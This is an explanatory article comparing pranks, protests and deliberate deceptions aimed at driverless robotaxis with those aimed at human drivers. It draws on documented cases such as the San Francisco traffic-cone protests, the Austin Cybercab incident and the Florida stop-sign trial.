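# Pranks and deliberate tricks against self-driving cars, compared with those against human drivers

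## How does a driverless car decide what to do, and what counts as tricking it?

A driverless car drives itself within a set area, with nobody ready to take over. Most people meet them as robotaxis, which passengers hail with a phone app. Since companies began running them on public streets, people have stepped in front of them to make them brake, boxed them in with traffic cones and shown them misleading signs. Some do it for fun or for an audience, others in protest or as research. People were doing similar things to human drivers long before that, and how the two compare depends a good deal on how the car detects someone stepping off the kerb and decides to brake.

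Driverless cars are no longer rare. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had roughly 4,000 of them in October 2026 and wants 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to Stumpf (2026), in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, about 51,000 a day, according to state regulator data reported by Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*. The Chinese company Baidu had expanded its Apollo Go service to 30 cities by October, according to 杨 (2026), in *百度Q3财报*, though that count seems to include cities where it is still testing, such as London.

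### From sensors to steering

A driverless car has to work out where it is, detect what is around it, predict how other road users will move, plan a response and then drive. Waymo's *How we've built the World's Most Experienced Urban Driver* (2021) lists the steps in this order. The software repeats them continuously while the car moves.

Before Waymo opens in a new area, it maps the lane markings, kerbs, crosswalks and stop signs. According to Waymo's general description of the system, the car then finds its position by matching live sensor data against this map, because satellite positioning can drop out. Waymo (2020) stresses that the map also gives the software a description of the road ahead before any sensor reaches it. If the map shows a stop sign at a corner, the software can check the camera's reading against it. But a map made in advance doesn't include the cones and temporary stop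 signs that road crews put out, which the car also has to obey.

Several kinds of sensor supply live information about the car's surroundings. Cameras detect colour and lettering, so they can read traffic lights and signs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return, which gives the distance and three-dimensional shape of whatever they hit. Radar does something similar with radio waves; it measures speed well and keeps working in rain, fog and snow. Microphones pick up sirens, often before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Waymo (2026), introducing the sixth generation of this equipment, says it combines sensors because they make up for each other's limits. Lidar and radar fill in where weather limits the cameras, and short-range lidar adds exact distances to what the cameras show. Waymo is describing its own product, but dividing the work among sensors this way is standard engineering.

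A photograph of a person has the right colours for a camera, but lidar detects only a flat sheet. A trick against a car with several kinds of sensor therefore usually has to fool more than one kind at once. Comparing sensors helps less with signs, because their meaning depends on colour and lettering, which only the cameras can read.

The software next predicts where each object might go. It labels the object, since a cyclist moves differently from a pedestrian or a truck, and computes many possible paths for it. Waymo says a single scene can contain hundreds of objects. In the planning stage, the software uses the predicted paths to choose the car's own lane, speed and steering.

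People are hard for a driverless car to interpret. In their survey of research, *Autonomous Vehicles that Interact with Pedestrians*, Rasouli and Tsotsos (2018) point out that driving is social as well as technical. A driver waiting to turn at a corner without traffic lights looks for a signal from another driver, and a pedestrian may look for one before crossing. Removing the human driver creates what they call a "social interaction void". Sensors measure a person's position and speed, and some software tries to estimate intentions from that. But someone stepping into the road to catch a bus can move exactly like someone stepping into it just to see the car stop. The planner has to brake for both, since either would get hurt if it didn't.

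### When the software cannot settle on a plan

If a driverless car cannot continue with confidence, it makes a safe stop, meaning it halts. Waymo's cars have a second computer, always running, that stops the car if the main one fails. A car that is working properly will also stop when the scene is too ambiguous. It may then drive off again by itself or stay there until staff retrieve it.

Remote assistance falls between those outcomes. Staff advise a driverless car from a distance when it is stuck, which Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) compares to phoning a friend. The car's software sends a question, such as which lane an odd arrangement of cones is meant to close, and a human agent answers after looking at live camera feeds and a 3D reconstruction of the scene. In the hardest cases, the agent can propose a path. The software considers the answer alongside its other information and can reject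 the advice, because it keeps control of the car throughout.

Nobody watches any particular car the whole time. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents were on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for roughly every 43 cars. This works only if most cars need no help most of the time.

Waymo says these agents are not drivers. Koopman, in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that they are, "in a very real sense", while granting that they don't operate the cars fully by remote control. The newsletter Changing Lanes sides more with Waymo and likens the job to air traffic control. It reports that Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, works in much the same way, whereas the Chinese operators Baidu and WeRide use actual remote driving. For somebody standing in front of the car, the label matters less than whether the agent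 or the car makes the final decision. On Waymo's account, even an agent who sees at once that the obstruction is a joke cannot make the car go.

A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 showed how this chain of fallbacks can fail without anyone tricking the cars. The traffic lights went dark, and Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. The company said afterwards that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in their requests for confirmation had created a backlog that delayed the answers. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith noted that some of the stranded robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. He also speculated that human agents were getting through but the cars might have been rejecting all their suggestions. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) finds a related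 limit in emergencies that need urgent intervention when the only human help is far away.

Smith has a more basic complaint, about the word "safe". The technical term for the state a car should reach when it can't continue driving is a "minimal risk condition", and he has argued for years that the definition needs a minimum standard. If a car pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver would not, he thinks it arguably belongs in a lower class of automation, among the systems that still need a human on call. He seems right about the problem, whether or not one accepts the classification, because a stop can protect the person in front of the car and still block the street behind it.

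### Driver assistance is a different machine

Most cars that people call self-driving do not work this way. SAE International's engineering standard, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), defines the numbered levels of automation and keeps the term "automated driving system" for Levels 3 to 5, where the system performs the complete driving task. *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, summarizes each level. At Level 2, which is driver assistance, the system steers, brakes and accelerates, but the human remains fully responsible and has to keep watching the road. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited service area and the human is a passenger. Robotaxis such as Waymo's are Level 4.

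The regulator, NHTSA, avoids the phrase "self-driving" because it too often misleads people about how much attention they need to pay. It also says that every car on sale in the United States needs its driver's full attention, and that consumers cannot buy a Level 4 car.

A video maker or a university laboratory can buy a car with driver assistance and test it however they like on private ground, but they can't buy a Waymo. Many of the famous demonstrations, in which a car is fooled by a fake object or an altered sign, therefore involve Level 2 systems. They are good evidence about how those systems perceive the road but weaker evidence about robotaxis, partly because the sensors differ (some driver-assistance systems use only cameras) and partly because a Level 2 design relies on a supervising human, whom the demonstration deliberately leaves idle. However, when a robotaxi is fooled, there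 is nobody in the driving seat to catch the mistake.

### Wrong about the world, or right and careful

Tricks on driverless cars come in two kinds, and the test is whether the car has its facts straight.

A perception trick makes a car or a person see something that is not there, or miss or misread something that is. For example, a car might brake for a life-size picture of a pedestrian because it mistakes the picture for a real person.

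Exploiting caution means making a car stop or yield by relying on its correct response to a real person or object. Suppose someone walking home with friends steps off the kerb in front of a robotaxi because he knows it will stop. The car makes no mistake by stopping, since there is a person in the road. Rasouli and Tsotsos wrote in 2018 that some people might step in front of automated vehicles to make them change route or to interrupt their work, much as people had already harassed robots in shopping malls.

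Better sensing is the natural remedy for a perception trick, but it doesn't help with the man on the kerb who steps out on purpose. A sharper camera would only make the car stop for him sooner. Rasouli and Tsotsos suggest that a vehicle able to understand such a person's true intention could act accordingly. Perhaps it could to some extent, since it might take another street or sound the horn. But even if the car identified his intention perfectly, he would still be in front of it. Programming the car to be bolder would endanger people who step out by accident, because they look the same as people who do it deliberately.

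Extreme caution can also cause crashes when nobody is exploiting it. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe an older case study of a 34-year-old woman who was extremely careful, and often hesitant, at yield and stop signs. She had four crashes in four years, none of them legally her fault. In three, another vehicle hit her from behind. Other drivers had expected her to behave as most people do. Making a driverless car as timid as possible could therefore expose it to crashes as well as pranks.

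The two kinds are sometimes hard to tell apart. If somebody puts a traffic cone in front of a robotaxi, the car correctly identifies a real cone, but there are no roadworks. It makes most sense to count this as exploiting caution, because the car is responding properly to a real object in its way. A counterfeit stop sign is also a real object, but it counts as a perception trick because it works only if the car mistakes it for an official instruction.

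### Who does it, and what falls outside

Teenagers play these tricks because they find it funny to make an empty car stop. Researchers call this kind of harassment "griefing", a term from online gaming. Video makers do it for views. Protesters do it to oppose robotaxis on their streets, and people who drive for a living have a financial reason to dislike the competition. Researchers do it to find weaknesses, and they publish the results. These motives make no difference to how the car's software responds, though they may matter to courts and engineers.

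Plenty of hostility towards robotaxis involves no trick. Stumpf's *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* recounts how people have set Waymo's cars on fire, smashed them and torn them apart. As a rough test, an act isn't a trick if it would work just as well on a parked car with its computer switched off, as arson or a hammer would. Police say the Denver man obstructed the cars with his own Toyota and with traffic cones, which depends on how the cars drive, and then threw eggs at them, which would work on a parked car too.

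Computer hacking is also separate, because an intruder who breaks into a car's software or communications doesn't need to put anything in the road for the car to react to. Waymo and NHTSA both deal with that threat under cybersecurity, which has its own defences.

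## How are human drivers baited and deceived on the road?

Both kinds of trick also work on human drivers. A driver may misread the road if somebody takes down a sign, and nearly any driver will brake for a person who steps out on purpose. But human drivers also have weaknesses that driverless cars don't, such as a temper. Much of what strangers do to them is baiting, which means deliberately provoking a driver, human or machine, into a reaction. Documented cases range from murder to a road-safety campaign.

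### The Florida stop sign

In 1997 a Florida jury found that three young people had caused three deaths by taking down a stop sign. An appeals court later overturned the convictions, so the case supports a narrower conclusion about the danger of interfering with what drivers see than the verdict suggested.

Shortly before midnight on February 7, 1996, Kevin Farr drove his Camaro into an intersection in Hillsborough County. A tractor-trailer with the right of way hit the car and killed Farr and his two passengers, Brian Hernandez and Randall White. All three were 18. Investigators found that the stop sign for traffic coming from Farr's direction was lying on the ground nearby.

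Local rumour led investigators to Thomas Miller and Christopher Cole, both 19, and Nissa Baillie, 20, who shared a mobile home. The three admitted stealing about 20 road signs in the area, some of which ended up in a river after the crash, but consistently denied touching the sign involved in the crash. The state charged them with manslaughter as well as theft.

The prosecution had no direct evidence, according to the Florida District Court of Appeal's *Miller v. State* (2001). Prosecutors argued that an approaching vehicle had interrupted the three while they were stealing the stop sign, so they left it on the ground, as they had sometimes done with other signs. The signs they admitted taking had all stood within five miles of the crash, and a warning sign just up the road was missing a bolt.

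The case against the defendants was weakest on timing. According to trial testimony, the stop sign was still standing the day before the crash. The defendants said they had stolen the other signs on a Friday, several days earlier, and one of the state's own witnesses had seen those signs at their home a couple of days before the crash. Only their friend Larry Jarrard connected the thefts to the stop sign's disappearance. When the prosecutor asked when the thefts had happened, he answered, "I believe they said the day before." The jury convicted all three defendants, and the judge sentenced each to 30 years in prison, suspended after 15. They stayed free on bond while they appealed.

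The appeal court reversed the manslaughter convictions on February 28, 2001, because of the prosecutor's closing speech. She had twice told the jurors that Jarrard was "relatively certain" of the date. She had also invited them to judge Miller's honesty by his eye movements on video, treating a deputy's training in body language as expert evidence. Two of the three judges called it an "extremely close case" but thought the evidence was just enough to go to a jury, and ordered a new trial. The third, Acting Chief Judge Blue, would have acquitted Miller because he thought the state had failed to establish a link in time between the stop sign and the thefts. The court reversed the other two defendants' convictions on the same grounds in *Cole v. State* (2001) and *Baillie v. State* (2001).

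The new trial never took place. According to the National Registry of Exonerations, a US database of wrongful convictions, the state attorney dropped the manslaughter charges that May, and the three did community service for the thefts. The registry also describes evidence in their favour. One man testified that the day before the crash he saw a truck backing towards the sign, and that the sign was down when he returned from lunch. A defence expert thought something had pushed the post over. After the trial, other witnesses said the sign had been down for days, which seems to conflict with the testimony that it was standing the day before. Jarrard said he had lied because the prosecutor had threatened him, which she denied.

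Nobody has established who or what brought the sign down, though coverage of the verdict, such as the Los Angeles Times (1997), may leave readers believing that pranksters killed three people. Even on the prosecution's theory, the thieves would have wanted the sign for themselves and endangered drivers only as a by-product, so this was not baiting.

The case shows how completely a driver can depend on a sign. A false sign might look odd, but a missing one leaves an ordinary stretch of roadside, so a driver who doesn't already know the intersection has no reason to slow down. A Waymo car could have relied on its stored map, whereas Farr, as far as anyone knows, had only what he could see in his headlights.

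### Rocks

Rock-throwing cases usually leave less doubt about what happened. On April 19, 2023, Joseph Koenig, Nicholas Karol-Chik and Zachary Kwak, all 18, collected landscaping rocks and drove around Jefferson County, Colorado, throwing them at oncoming traffic. The last rock of the night went through the windshield of 20-year-old Alexa Bartell's car and killed her. The three saw her car leave the road, but instead of calling for help, they drove back past it and took a photograph.

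Kwak and Karol-Chik pleaded guilty to lesser crimes and testified against Koenig. The Colorado Sun reports that Karol-Chik received 45 years in prison and Kwak 32. The jury found that Koenig threw the fatal rock, and he received life without parole plus 60 years for his other crimes. His lawyers told Denver7 that they planned to appeal.

According to the First Judicial District Attorney's Office's *Zachary Kwak Sentenced to the Maximum of 32 Years in Prison* (2025), the jury convicted Koenig of first-degree murder by "extreme indifference". In Colorado, this offence covers knowingly creating a grave risk of death to people in general, so prosecutors didn't have to prove that Koenig had set out to kill. Kwak was sentenced to 32 years, though he insisted that he had only gathered rocks and handed them to the others. The judge plainly doubted this, but Kwak had in any case pleaded guilty to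 assault.

At his sentencing, Koenig said that the three hadn't intended to hurt anybody, but that looking back, it seemed obvious someone would get hurt or killed. He had an incentive to say this, but it's still believable that the three teenagers had thought about hitting cars and hardly at all about the people inside.

Long sentences in Colorado have not ended the practice elsewhere. In August 2026, two boys in Chester County, Pennsylvania, faced charges of throwing rocks, sticks and logs from an overpass and damaging 17 vehicles, according to 6abc's *Boys charged after 17 vehicles damaged by objects thrown from overpass* (2026). In October, police in Charlotte, North Carolina, charged two 11-year-olds after a caller reported children on e-bikes throwing rocks at passing cars, according to WSOC TV's *Two 11-year-olds arrested, charged after throwing rocks at cars while riding e-bikes*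 (2026). If the charges are right, these children did something similar to what Koenig did, and luck explains a good part of the different outcomes.

Throwing rocks at cars is mostly an attack rather than a trick, since it would damage a parked car too. It belongs in this comparison partly because people so often treat it as a joke (a 6abc photo caption calls the overpass case a "dangerous prank") and partly because the driver's reaction adds to the danger. A loud impact can set off a startle response, the involuntary human reaction to a sudden threat, which can delay or distort braking and steering. Even a rock that only cracks the glass might therefore cause a driver to swerve into the next lane.

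### Crashes for money and crashes from anger

Fraudsters bait drivers more methodically than pranksters do. In what British insurers call an induced accident, a driver brakes hard unnecessarily so that the stranger behind runs into them, then claims for damage and injuries. The fraud pays because insurers and courts usually start by assuming that the driver behind was too close or wasn't looking. That assumption is often correct, which makes the deception hard to prove.

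The fraudster relies on the driver behind failing to stop, which is nearly the reverse of exploiting caution. If that driver had left enough room and was paying attention, they would stop in time and the fraudster would have nothing to claim for.

The Insurance Fraud Bureau, which British insurers fund to investigate organised fraud, examined 2.7 million motor claims from October 2019 to the end of 2020. It linked more than 170,000 of them, about one in sixteen, to suspected "crash for cash" networks. This figure is a poor guide to how many innocent drivers were tricked, because in some staged collisions the people in both cars are in on the fraud, and some reported accidents never happened. Plenty of the suspected claims may also have been honest.

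Drivers also brake in front of each other as a punishment. Someone who thinks the car behind is too close may brake to frighten its driver, who may then overtake and do the same. In a survey published in 2016 by the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety, an American research charity, about half of US drivers admitted to tailgating someone on purpose in the past year. About a quarter said they had tried to stop another driver from changing lanes. This can amount to right-of-way bullying, which means forcing a road user to yield when they have the right to go first. Around 3% said they had deliberately bumped or rammed another vehicle. People tend to understate their own bad behaviour, so the real shares are probably higher.

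Provocation of this kind doesn't need deception. The other driver can see what is going on and still reacts out of anger. Baiting a person is also risky for whoever starts it, because they can't predict how the person will respond. In the same survey, about 4% of drivers said they had got out of their car to confront someone.

### Illusions with official backing

Road authorities also openly play with drivers' perception. Lettering on the road surface is a mild example. Scientific American's *Urban Illusions* explains that words such as "children crossing" are stretched, which makes them easy to read from an approaching car.

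For a week in September 2010, a safety group called Preventable used the same principle near a school in West Vancouver, British Columbia, where drivers saw what looked like a young girl chasing a ball across the road. She was a flat picture on the road surface that seemed to stand up as a car approached. The local police, the school district and the municipality all supported the project, according to Mikiverse Headline News' *3D Illusion in Street Tries to Change Drivers' Attitudes* (2010). Critics feared that drivers would swerve or brake abruptly. Preventable's spokesman, David Dunne, replied that the group had assessed the risks in detail and that the girl looked like a cartoon. A sign before the picture also told drivers that they were probably not expecting children to run into the road.

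It is much less clear how drivers reacted when they saw her. The organisers said in 2010 that they were monitoring the effect on behaviour. Eight years later they installed the picture again for a few days in the nearby city of Burnaby. In their announcement, Education News Canada's *New Survey Reveals Unsafe School Zones During 2018 Back-to-School Week* (2018), they called the first outing highly successful at "generating conversation" but gave no figures for speed or braking. One of Preventable's directors also said in the announcement that deaths and hospital admissions among child pedestrians had not changed in ten years. Those numbers are no evidence that the picture worked, though nobody could reasonably expect one picture to change them in a week.

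The organisers gave drivers enough warning to remove most of the surprise. Burnaby Now's *Running over 'Pavement Patty' gives Burnaby motorists pause* quotes them as saying that they chose a street with clear sight lines so as not to startle anyone, and that the figure emerged slowly. They had also kept the picture out of use since 2010 so that drivers wouldn't get used to it.

In 2008, Philadelphia began laying fake speed bumps, flat plastic markings that look from a distance like solid objects sticking up from the road. The Associated Press interviewed about two dozen people who had driven over them, and only a few said they had braked. One of those few, Cathy Campbell, said she did a double-take and tapped her brakes because "you don't know what you are facing". In one family, a 17-year-old who had held a licence for two weeks slowed down, while his father drove straight on.

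*Demonstration and Evaluation of the Heed the Speed Pedestrian Safety Program* (Blomberg, Thomas and Marziani, 2012) reports more favourable results from measurements on the street, with traffic slowing to some extent at six of the seven measured sites that had the markings. The two findings may be compatible, since a driver can ease off slightly without remembering it as braking. But the evidence that the illusion itself slowed traffic is fairly weak. The city was also putting up new speed-limit signs in the same police districts, and it measured different streets at different times, so Blomberg and colleagues treat each street as a separate case study. Blomberg had also helped develop the programme he was evaluating. Pedestrian crashes did not fall in the test districts compared with the rest of the city, although most streets in those districts had no fake bumps.

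An earlier trial in the Phoenix area suggests that such a trick soon stops working. On one of three streets, the share of drivers keeping to the limit nearly doubled, but the effect faded within months. A Phoenix police officer told the Associated Press that the bumps had worked well "until people found out what they were". Blomberg answered that the markings would still remind people to slow down after the novelty had gone. That may be right, but drivers who recognize the markings are no longer deceived, so the markings then work only as a sign.

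Crosswalks that appear to float above the road have caused more worry. Cincinnati considered them for streets near schools, but its officials recommended against them because of guidance from the Federal Highway Administration. According to Smart Cities Dive, the agency found that a "significant percentage" of drivers swerved in one field experiment, and that as many as one in ten might make an evasive or erratic manoeuvre on first seeing the design. The agency ruled out further trials on the road. According to the city's summary, which Smart Cities Connect published, the drivers may have mistaken the markings for real raised objects, and they swerved less over time. Medford, Massachusetts, said its own version had caused no such trouble, but its first one was on a driveway.

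Swerving around a solid object in the road is often sensible, so these drivers were reacting reasonably to something that wasn't there. The floating crosswalk is therefore a perception trick, even though the people who painted it meant well. Its effect varied between drivers. Most drivers in the experiment apparently carried on, while those who swerved put themselves and others at risk.

### Why nobody knows how common it is

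There seems to be no reliable count of how often people deliberately bait or deceive human drivers. Police and prosecutors classify an act mainly by its outcome, so throwing the same kind of rock can lead to a vandalism case in one county and a murder trial in another, and neither label shows that someone was throwing things at traffic for fun. Crash reports also cover vehicles and injuries much better than motives. After a fatal crash in Florida, a full investigation and five years of litigation didn't settle whether anyone had tampered with a road sign on the night in question.

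The available figures measure only related behaviour. The British insurance total covers several kinds of suspected fraud, and the American survey records what drivers will admit to. Neither can be used to test the common argument that serious cases are rare because most people are not murderers.

Harmless incidents are the least likely to be recorded. A driver who swerves around a prank and gets home safely has little reason to report it, and often no proof. A robotaxi, by contrast, has cameras on every side and an operator that wants to know why it stopped. A count of known incidents would therefore make driverless cars look like the more frequent target even if strangers targeted both equally often.

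## What have people done to driverless cars on public roads?

In publicly known cases, driverless cars have nearly always stopped when people interfered with them. There seems to be no well-documented case of a prankster making an empty car swerve and crash, though this is a common fear. The closest incidents involved test cars in Arizona before 2019, with an employee on board. Stopping has also caused problems, mostly for the people inside.

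### Test cars in Chandler

Waymo began testing its vans in the suburbs of Phoenix in 2016, almost always with a backup driver who could take over. A detective told KTAR News that by the start of 2019, police in Chandler, one of those suburbs, knew of at least 21 attacks on the vans (*Waymo drivers coming under physical attack in Phoenix area*, 2019). People threw rocks, slashed tyres and threatened a Waymo employee with a pipe. Police arrested one man who had aimed a gun at a van as it passed his driveway.

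Most of this would work on any vehicle, so it wasn't trickery. The main exception was a Jeep that ran Waymo's vans off the road at least six times, according to Arizona Republic reporter Ryan Randazzo. In a KGOU interview, *Why Phoenix Area Residents Are Attacking Waymo's Self-Driving Fleet* (2019), he said the Jeep would slam on its brakes or head straight for a van, forcing the backup driver to take control. He considered this handover dangerous in itself because it happened in the middle of an emergency.

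One police officer wrote that Waymo's drivers were going back to manual control because they worried about what the other driver might do, according to the New York Times reporter Romero (2019). So nobody outside Waymo knows how the software would have handled the Jeep by itself. The Chandler cases show that an aggressive driver can force a van off the road when a person has just taken the wheel, but they are weak evidence about a car with nobody in it.

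Randazzo said hardly any of the attackers were reacting to bad driving. Some people disliked having the technology tested on their streets, or worried about the cameras or drivers' jobs. Some, including the man with the gun, mentioned a pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona in 2018. Arkansas Online quotes the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, who thought people were "lashing out justifiably" and compared the cars to strike-breakers. Phoenix New Times described the culprits as "angry, upset, or just bored".

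Few of these cases seem to have led to prosecution. Backup drivers told the police that Waymo preferred not to prosecute. Randazzo said this was because the company was launching a ride service and didn't want the publicity. Waymo said the attacks involved only a small fraction of the 25,000 miles its vans drove in Arizona each day. If the vans had covered that distance every day for two years, the attacks the police recorded would amount to about one per 870,000 miles. The true rate was probably higher, because the fleet must have driven less at first and some attacks surely went unreported.

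Milder provocations drew less attention. In 2019 Eric Meyhofer, who ran Uber's self-driving programme, said that people "bully these cars". Gizmodo reported that he meant drivers who tailgated them or didn't let them go first at four-way stops, as well as hostile pedestrians. Kyle Vogt, the founder of the robotaxi company Cruise, had a series of videos of people jumping in front of driverless cars to test them. In *Tesla Cybercab Challenged by Idiot*, Herger (2026) excuses some of these people, saying that it was late and they had been drinking.

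### San Francisco's traffic cones

In 2023 an anonymous group of anti-car activists called Safe Street Rebel began immobilising San Francisco's robotaxis with traffic cones. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes two masked people running into the street, putting a cone on a Cruise or Waymo car and checking that it was empty before they cycled off. The car flashed its lights and did not move. By August the group had done this dozens of times.

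The activists said they acted because robotaxis blocked buses and emergency vehicles, added to traffic and were "a surveillance nightmare" (Taylor, 2023, *Angry San Franciscans are sabotaging Waymo and Cruise robotaxis*). They also objected to companies using the city as a testing ground. One member told AFP, in a story carried by SpaceDaily, that driverless cars were just "another way to entrench car dominance", an objection that would apply even if the cars drove perfectly.

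The cones were also meant to be funny. One organiser told NPR, in a story on KQED's site, that the group liked the image of a car with billions of dollars behind it "being disabled by a common traffic cone". California's Public Utilities Commission, which regulates robotaxi services, was about to vote on letting both companies carry passengers around the clock. The group told Disconnect that it announced a "Week of Cone" to draw attention to the hearing.

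As far as anyone outside the companies can tell, the cars were behaving sensibly. The activists suspected that a cone got in the way of the sensors, and *Disabling Self-Driving Cars with a Traffic Cone* (Schneier, 2023) quotes a passage pointing out that a human driver couldn't drive safely with one there either. But a human driver would get out and remove it. The protest exploited the cars' caution and mainly showed that they couldn't remove a cone themselves, so Waymo and Cruise had to send people. A Mission Local reporter watched the activists stop one car from each company in the middle of a street. The activists told the publication that a team could arrive within ten minutes.

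The activists objected to driverless cars blocking the street, but their protest made the cars block it. Cruise replied that obstructing its cars risked creating congestion, a self-serving point but one that is hard to dispute. The fire department had logged 66 incidents involving robotaxis since May 2022, including some in which they blocked fire engines. Nothing suggests that cones caused any of these incidents, but a car stopped by a cone could also have blocked a fire engine. The activists took care to choose empty cars, which protected riders but not other people who needed the road clear.

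The protest didn't stop the expansion. The commission postponed its vote, as Axios' *Robotaxis face their moment of truth* (2023) reported, but approved round-the-clock service in August by three votes to one. Cruise left the roads within months, after an accident that injured a pedestrian.

Residents of Santa Monica, California, used similar tactics in 2025 because they were sick of the beeping from Waymo's charging sites. They put cones, parked vehicles and their own bodies in the way of cars entering or leaving, and called it "stacking the Waymos". Waymo called the police at least six times, according to the Santa Monica Daily Press.

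### People trapped inside

Other people have targeted driverless cars without checking whether they were empty, or because they were occupied. In February 2024 a man in San Francisco tried to cover the sensors of a Waymo carrying Robert Moreno and his husband. In *SF couple describes feeling 'trapped' riding in Waymo driverless car* (Pena, 2024), Moreno says he felt "some panic". A week later a crowd in the city's Chinatown surrounded another Waymo, smashed its windows and set it on fire with fireworks, according to *Videos show San Francisco crowd destroying Waymo robotaxi* (Mollman, 2024). This was plain destruction. PopSci's *A crowd torched a Waymo robotaxi in San Francisco* reports that the car was empty and nobody was hurt.

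That autumn, two men stood in front of a Waymo at a red light and demanded the phone number of the passenger, who gave her name as Amina V. The car waited while she repeatedly asked them to move and told them they were holding up traffic. She told KQED that the incident lasted a few minutes. The car stayed stopped after the men left and started moving again only around the time she reached support staff. The staff offered to call the police, but she declined. They later gave her a free ride. She said she might use a driverless car again.

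In a more frightening attack, reported in March 2026, a man hammered on the windows of a Waymo, tried to open its locked doors and said he wanted to kill the passengers. One passenger, Fulop, didn't think it was safe to get out and run. When the passengers called Waymo's support line, the company said it would not direct the car away while someone was standing near it, according to The Star's *Trapped! Inside a self-driving car during an anti-robot attack* (2026).

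Sherman Watson had a similar experience late on the night of May 9, 2026. He was in the front passenger seat of a Waymo in San Francisco's Marina District when two men stopped it, climbed on it and smashed its windows. He asked remote support to move the car, but the staff declined, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1599* (2026). Watson couldn't sound the horn either. He was stuck for about ten minutes and thought the men would kill him. Afterwards he reported a possible cut from the glass and went to therapy.

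The case became public in July, when the San Francisco Chronicle interviewed Watson. He had been trying to get the car's video of the attack, but Waymo refused, according to *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026). The police filed the attack as "malicious mischief". They could not seek a warrant for the video unless Waymo itself wanted to press charges.

Waymo's rule is reasonable because a car that pulls away from people leaning on it or standing in front of it could kill one of them, and the person approving the move would be watching remotely through cameras. A human taxi driver might well reverse, edge forward or sound the horn, and some would drive off and risk hurting an attacker. The rule protects everyone outside the car, including the attackers, but it also lets the attackers decide how long the rider stays there.

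### The Cybercab in Austin

In September 2026 somebody posted a video of a man in Austin, Texas, jumping into the road in front of a Tesla Cybercab, a robotaxi with no steering wheel or pedals. He then ran alongside the car and stepped back into the street, and he seems to have tried twice more, the last time without leaving the pavement. The Cybercab stopped every time, according to Carscoops' *PSA*. A Chinese report, 深圳新闻网's *美国男子伸脚、跳跃 反复逼停无人驾驶出租车* (2026), adds that it braked hard repeatedly and ended up stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on.

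The driver of a blue Jeep got stuck behind the Cybercab, then changed lanes and passed it. Nobody appears to have been hurt, but Carscoops points out that there could have been a crash if the Jeep's driver hadn't been paying attention. The man took the larger risk. Herger notes that driverless cars also need distance to brake, so even one whose software reacts perfectly will hit someone who jumps out too late.

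These reports don't identify the man or mention an arrest. They rely almost entirely on the clip, which doesn't establish whether anyone was inside the Cybercab or whether the man had tried the same thing before filming began.

### Did anyone make a car swerve?

In eight of the episodes described above, people relied on how the car drives or on its staying put. It makes sense to count only these when testing the fear that cars will swerve and crash, and to leave out the fires and smashed windows on empty cars.

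| Episode | What the car did | Who was most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Jeep in Chandler, by 2018 | Left the road after a backup driver took over | Backup drivers and other traffic |
| Traffic cones, San Francisco, 2023 | Stopped | People held up behind it |
| Covering of sensors, San Francisco, 2024 | Stood still | Two riders |
| Men demanding a phone number, San Francisco, 2024 | Stood still | The rider |
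| Blockade in Santa Monica, 2025 | Could not get in or out | The protesters, slightly |
| Attack on Fulop's car, reported in 2026 | Stood still | The riders |
| Attack on Watson's car, San Francisco, 2026 | Stood still | The rider |
| Cybercab in Austin, 2026 | Braked to a stop each time | The man and the driver behind |

Seven of the eight episodes led to a stop, and one led to a dangerous manoeuvre with a human at the controls. The episodes included dozens of separate stops and at least six occasions when the Jeep forced a van off the road. Riders bore most of the risk in four episodes. The person provoking the car was in serious danger from it only in Austin.

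The Denver egg-throwing case would add more examples of cars stopping, and the teenagers who have harassed robotaxis this year would probably add others. Pranksters have also tried a stop sign printed on a shirt and called a crowd of robotaxis to one street, but neither is a way to make a car swerve.

This record fits what one would expect from the design. A car that detects a person or an unexplained object in its way can usually brake, which is simpler than steering into a space that might contain somebody else. But a boxed-in car doesn't always stay still. Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* (2026) reports that one robotaxi got out by driving through the bollards, though this was probably not a prank, since bollards are ordinary street furniture. Ziwen Wan, a computer scientist at the University of California, Irvine, found that ordinary objects by the road could make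 open-source driving software swerve as well as stop abruptly, but his results don't apply specifically to Waymo or Cruise.

Stopping can also be dangerous. *When Stopping Fails* (2026) lists incidents in which driverless cars caused trouble by stopping, mostly with no prankster involved. In one, in 2023, around ten robotaxis stopped at once in San Francisco's North Beach and blocked the road. The list also includes complaints from a California hearing that cars stopped suddenly and caused accidents, and that one delayed police on their way to a mass shooting. The Austin prank could have caused a rear-end collision without any swerve.

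### What goes unrecorded

There have obviously been more than eight episodes in about nine years. Several of these eight are public only because somebody filmed them and the video spread. People share clips that are funny or alarming, so a clip of a car simply driving around a prankster would rarely appear. People who film their own pranks may also leave out the failed attempts. The clips are decent evidence that a car stopped on a particular day, but they are almost useless for judging how often people try these pranks.

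Company statements have the opposite bias. Waymo called cases like Amina's "exceedingly rare" and said it was giving about 100,000 rides a week, but it didn't say how many of those rides people had blocked. In Chandler, the police counted at least 21 attacks, while Waymo said that only a handful had merited reporting. Both accounts could be right, because Waymo decided which attacks merited a report. Waymo also holds the video, as Watson discovered.

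Official data is better on crashes. Waymo publishes comparisons of its crash rates with those of human drivers, covering 170.7 million driverless miles through the end of 2025, and updates them in step with the crash reports that operators must send to NHTSA. If a prankster had made a robotaxi swerve into a wall, there would probably be a record of the crash, and very likely a news story, which is the best reason to take the absence of such cases seriously. But the record might not mention the prankster, particularly if he ran away before anyone arrived.

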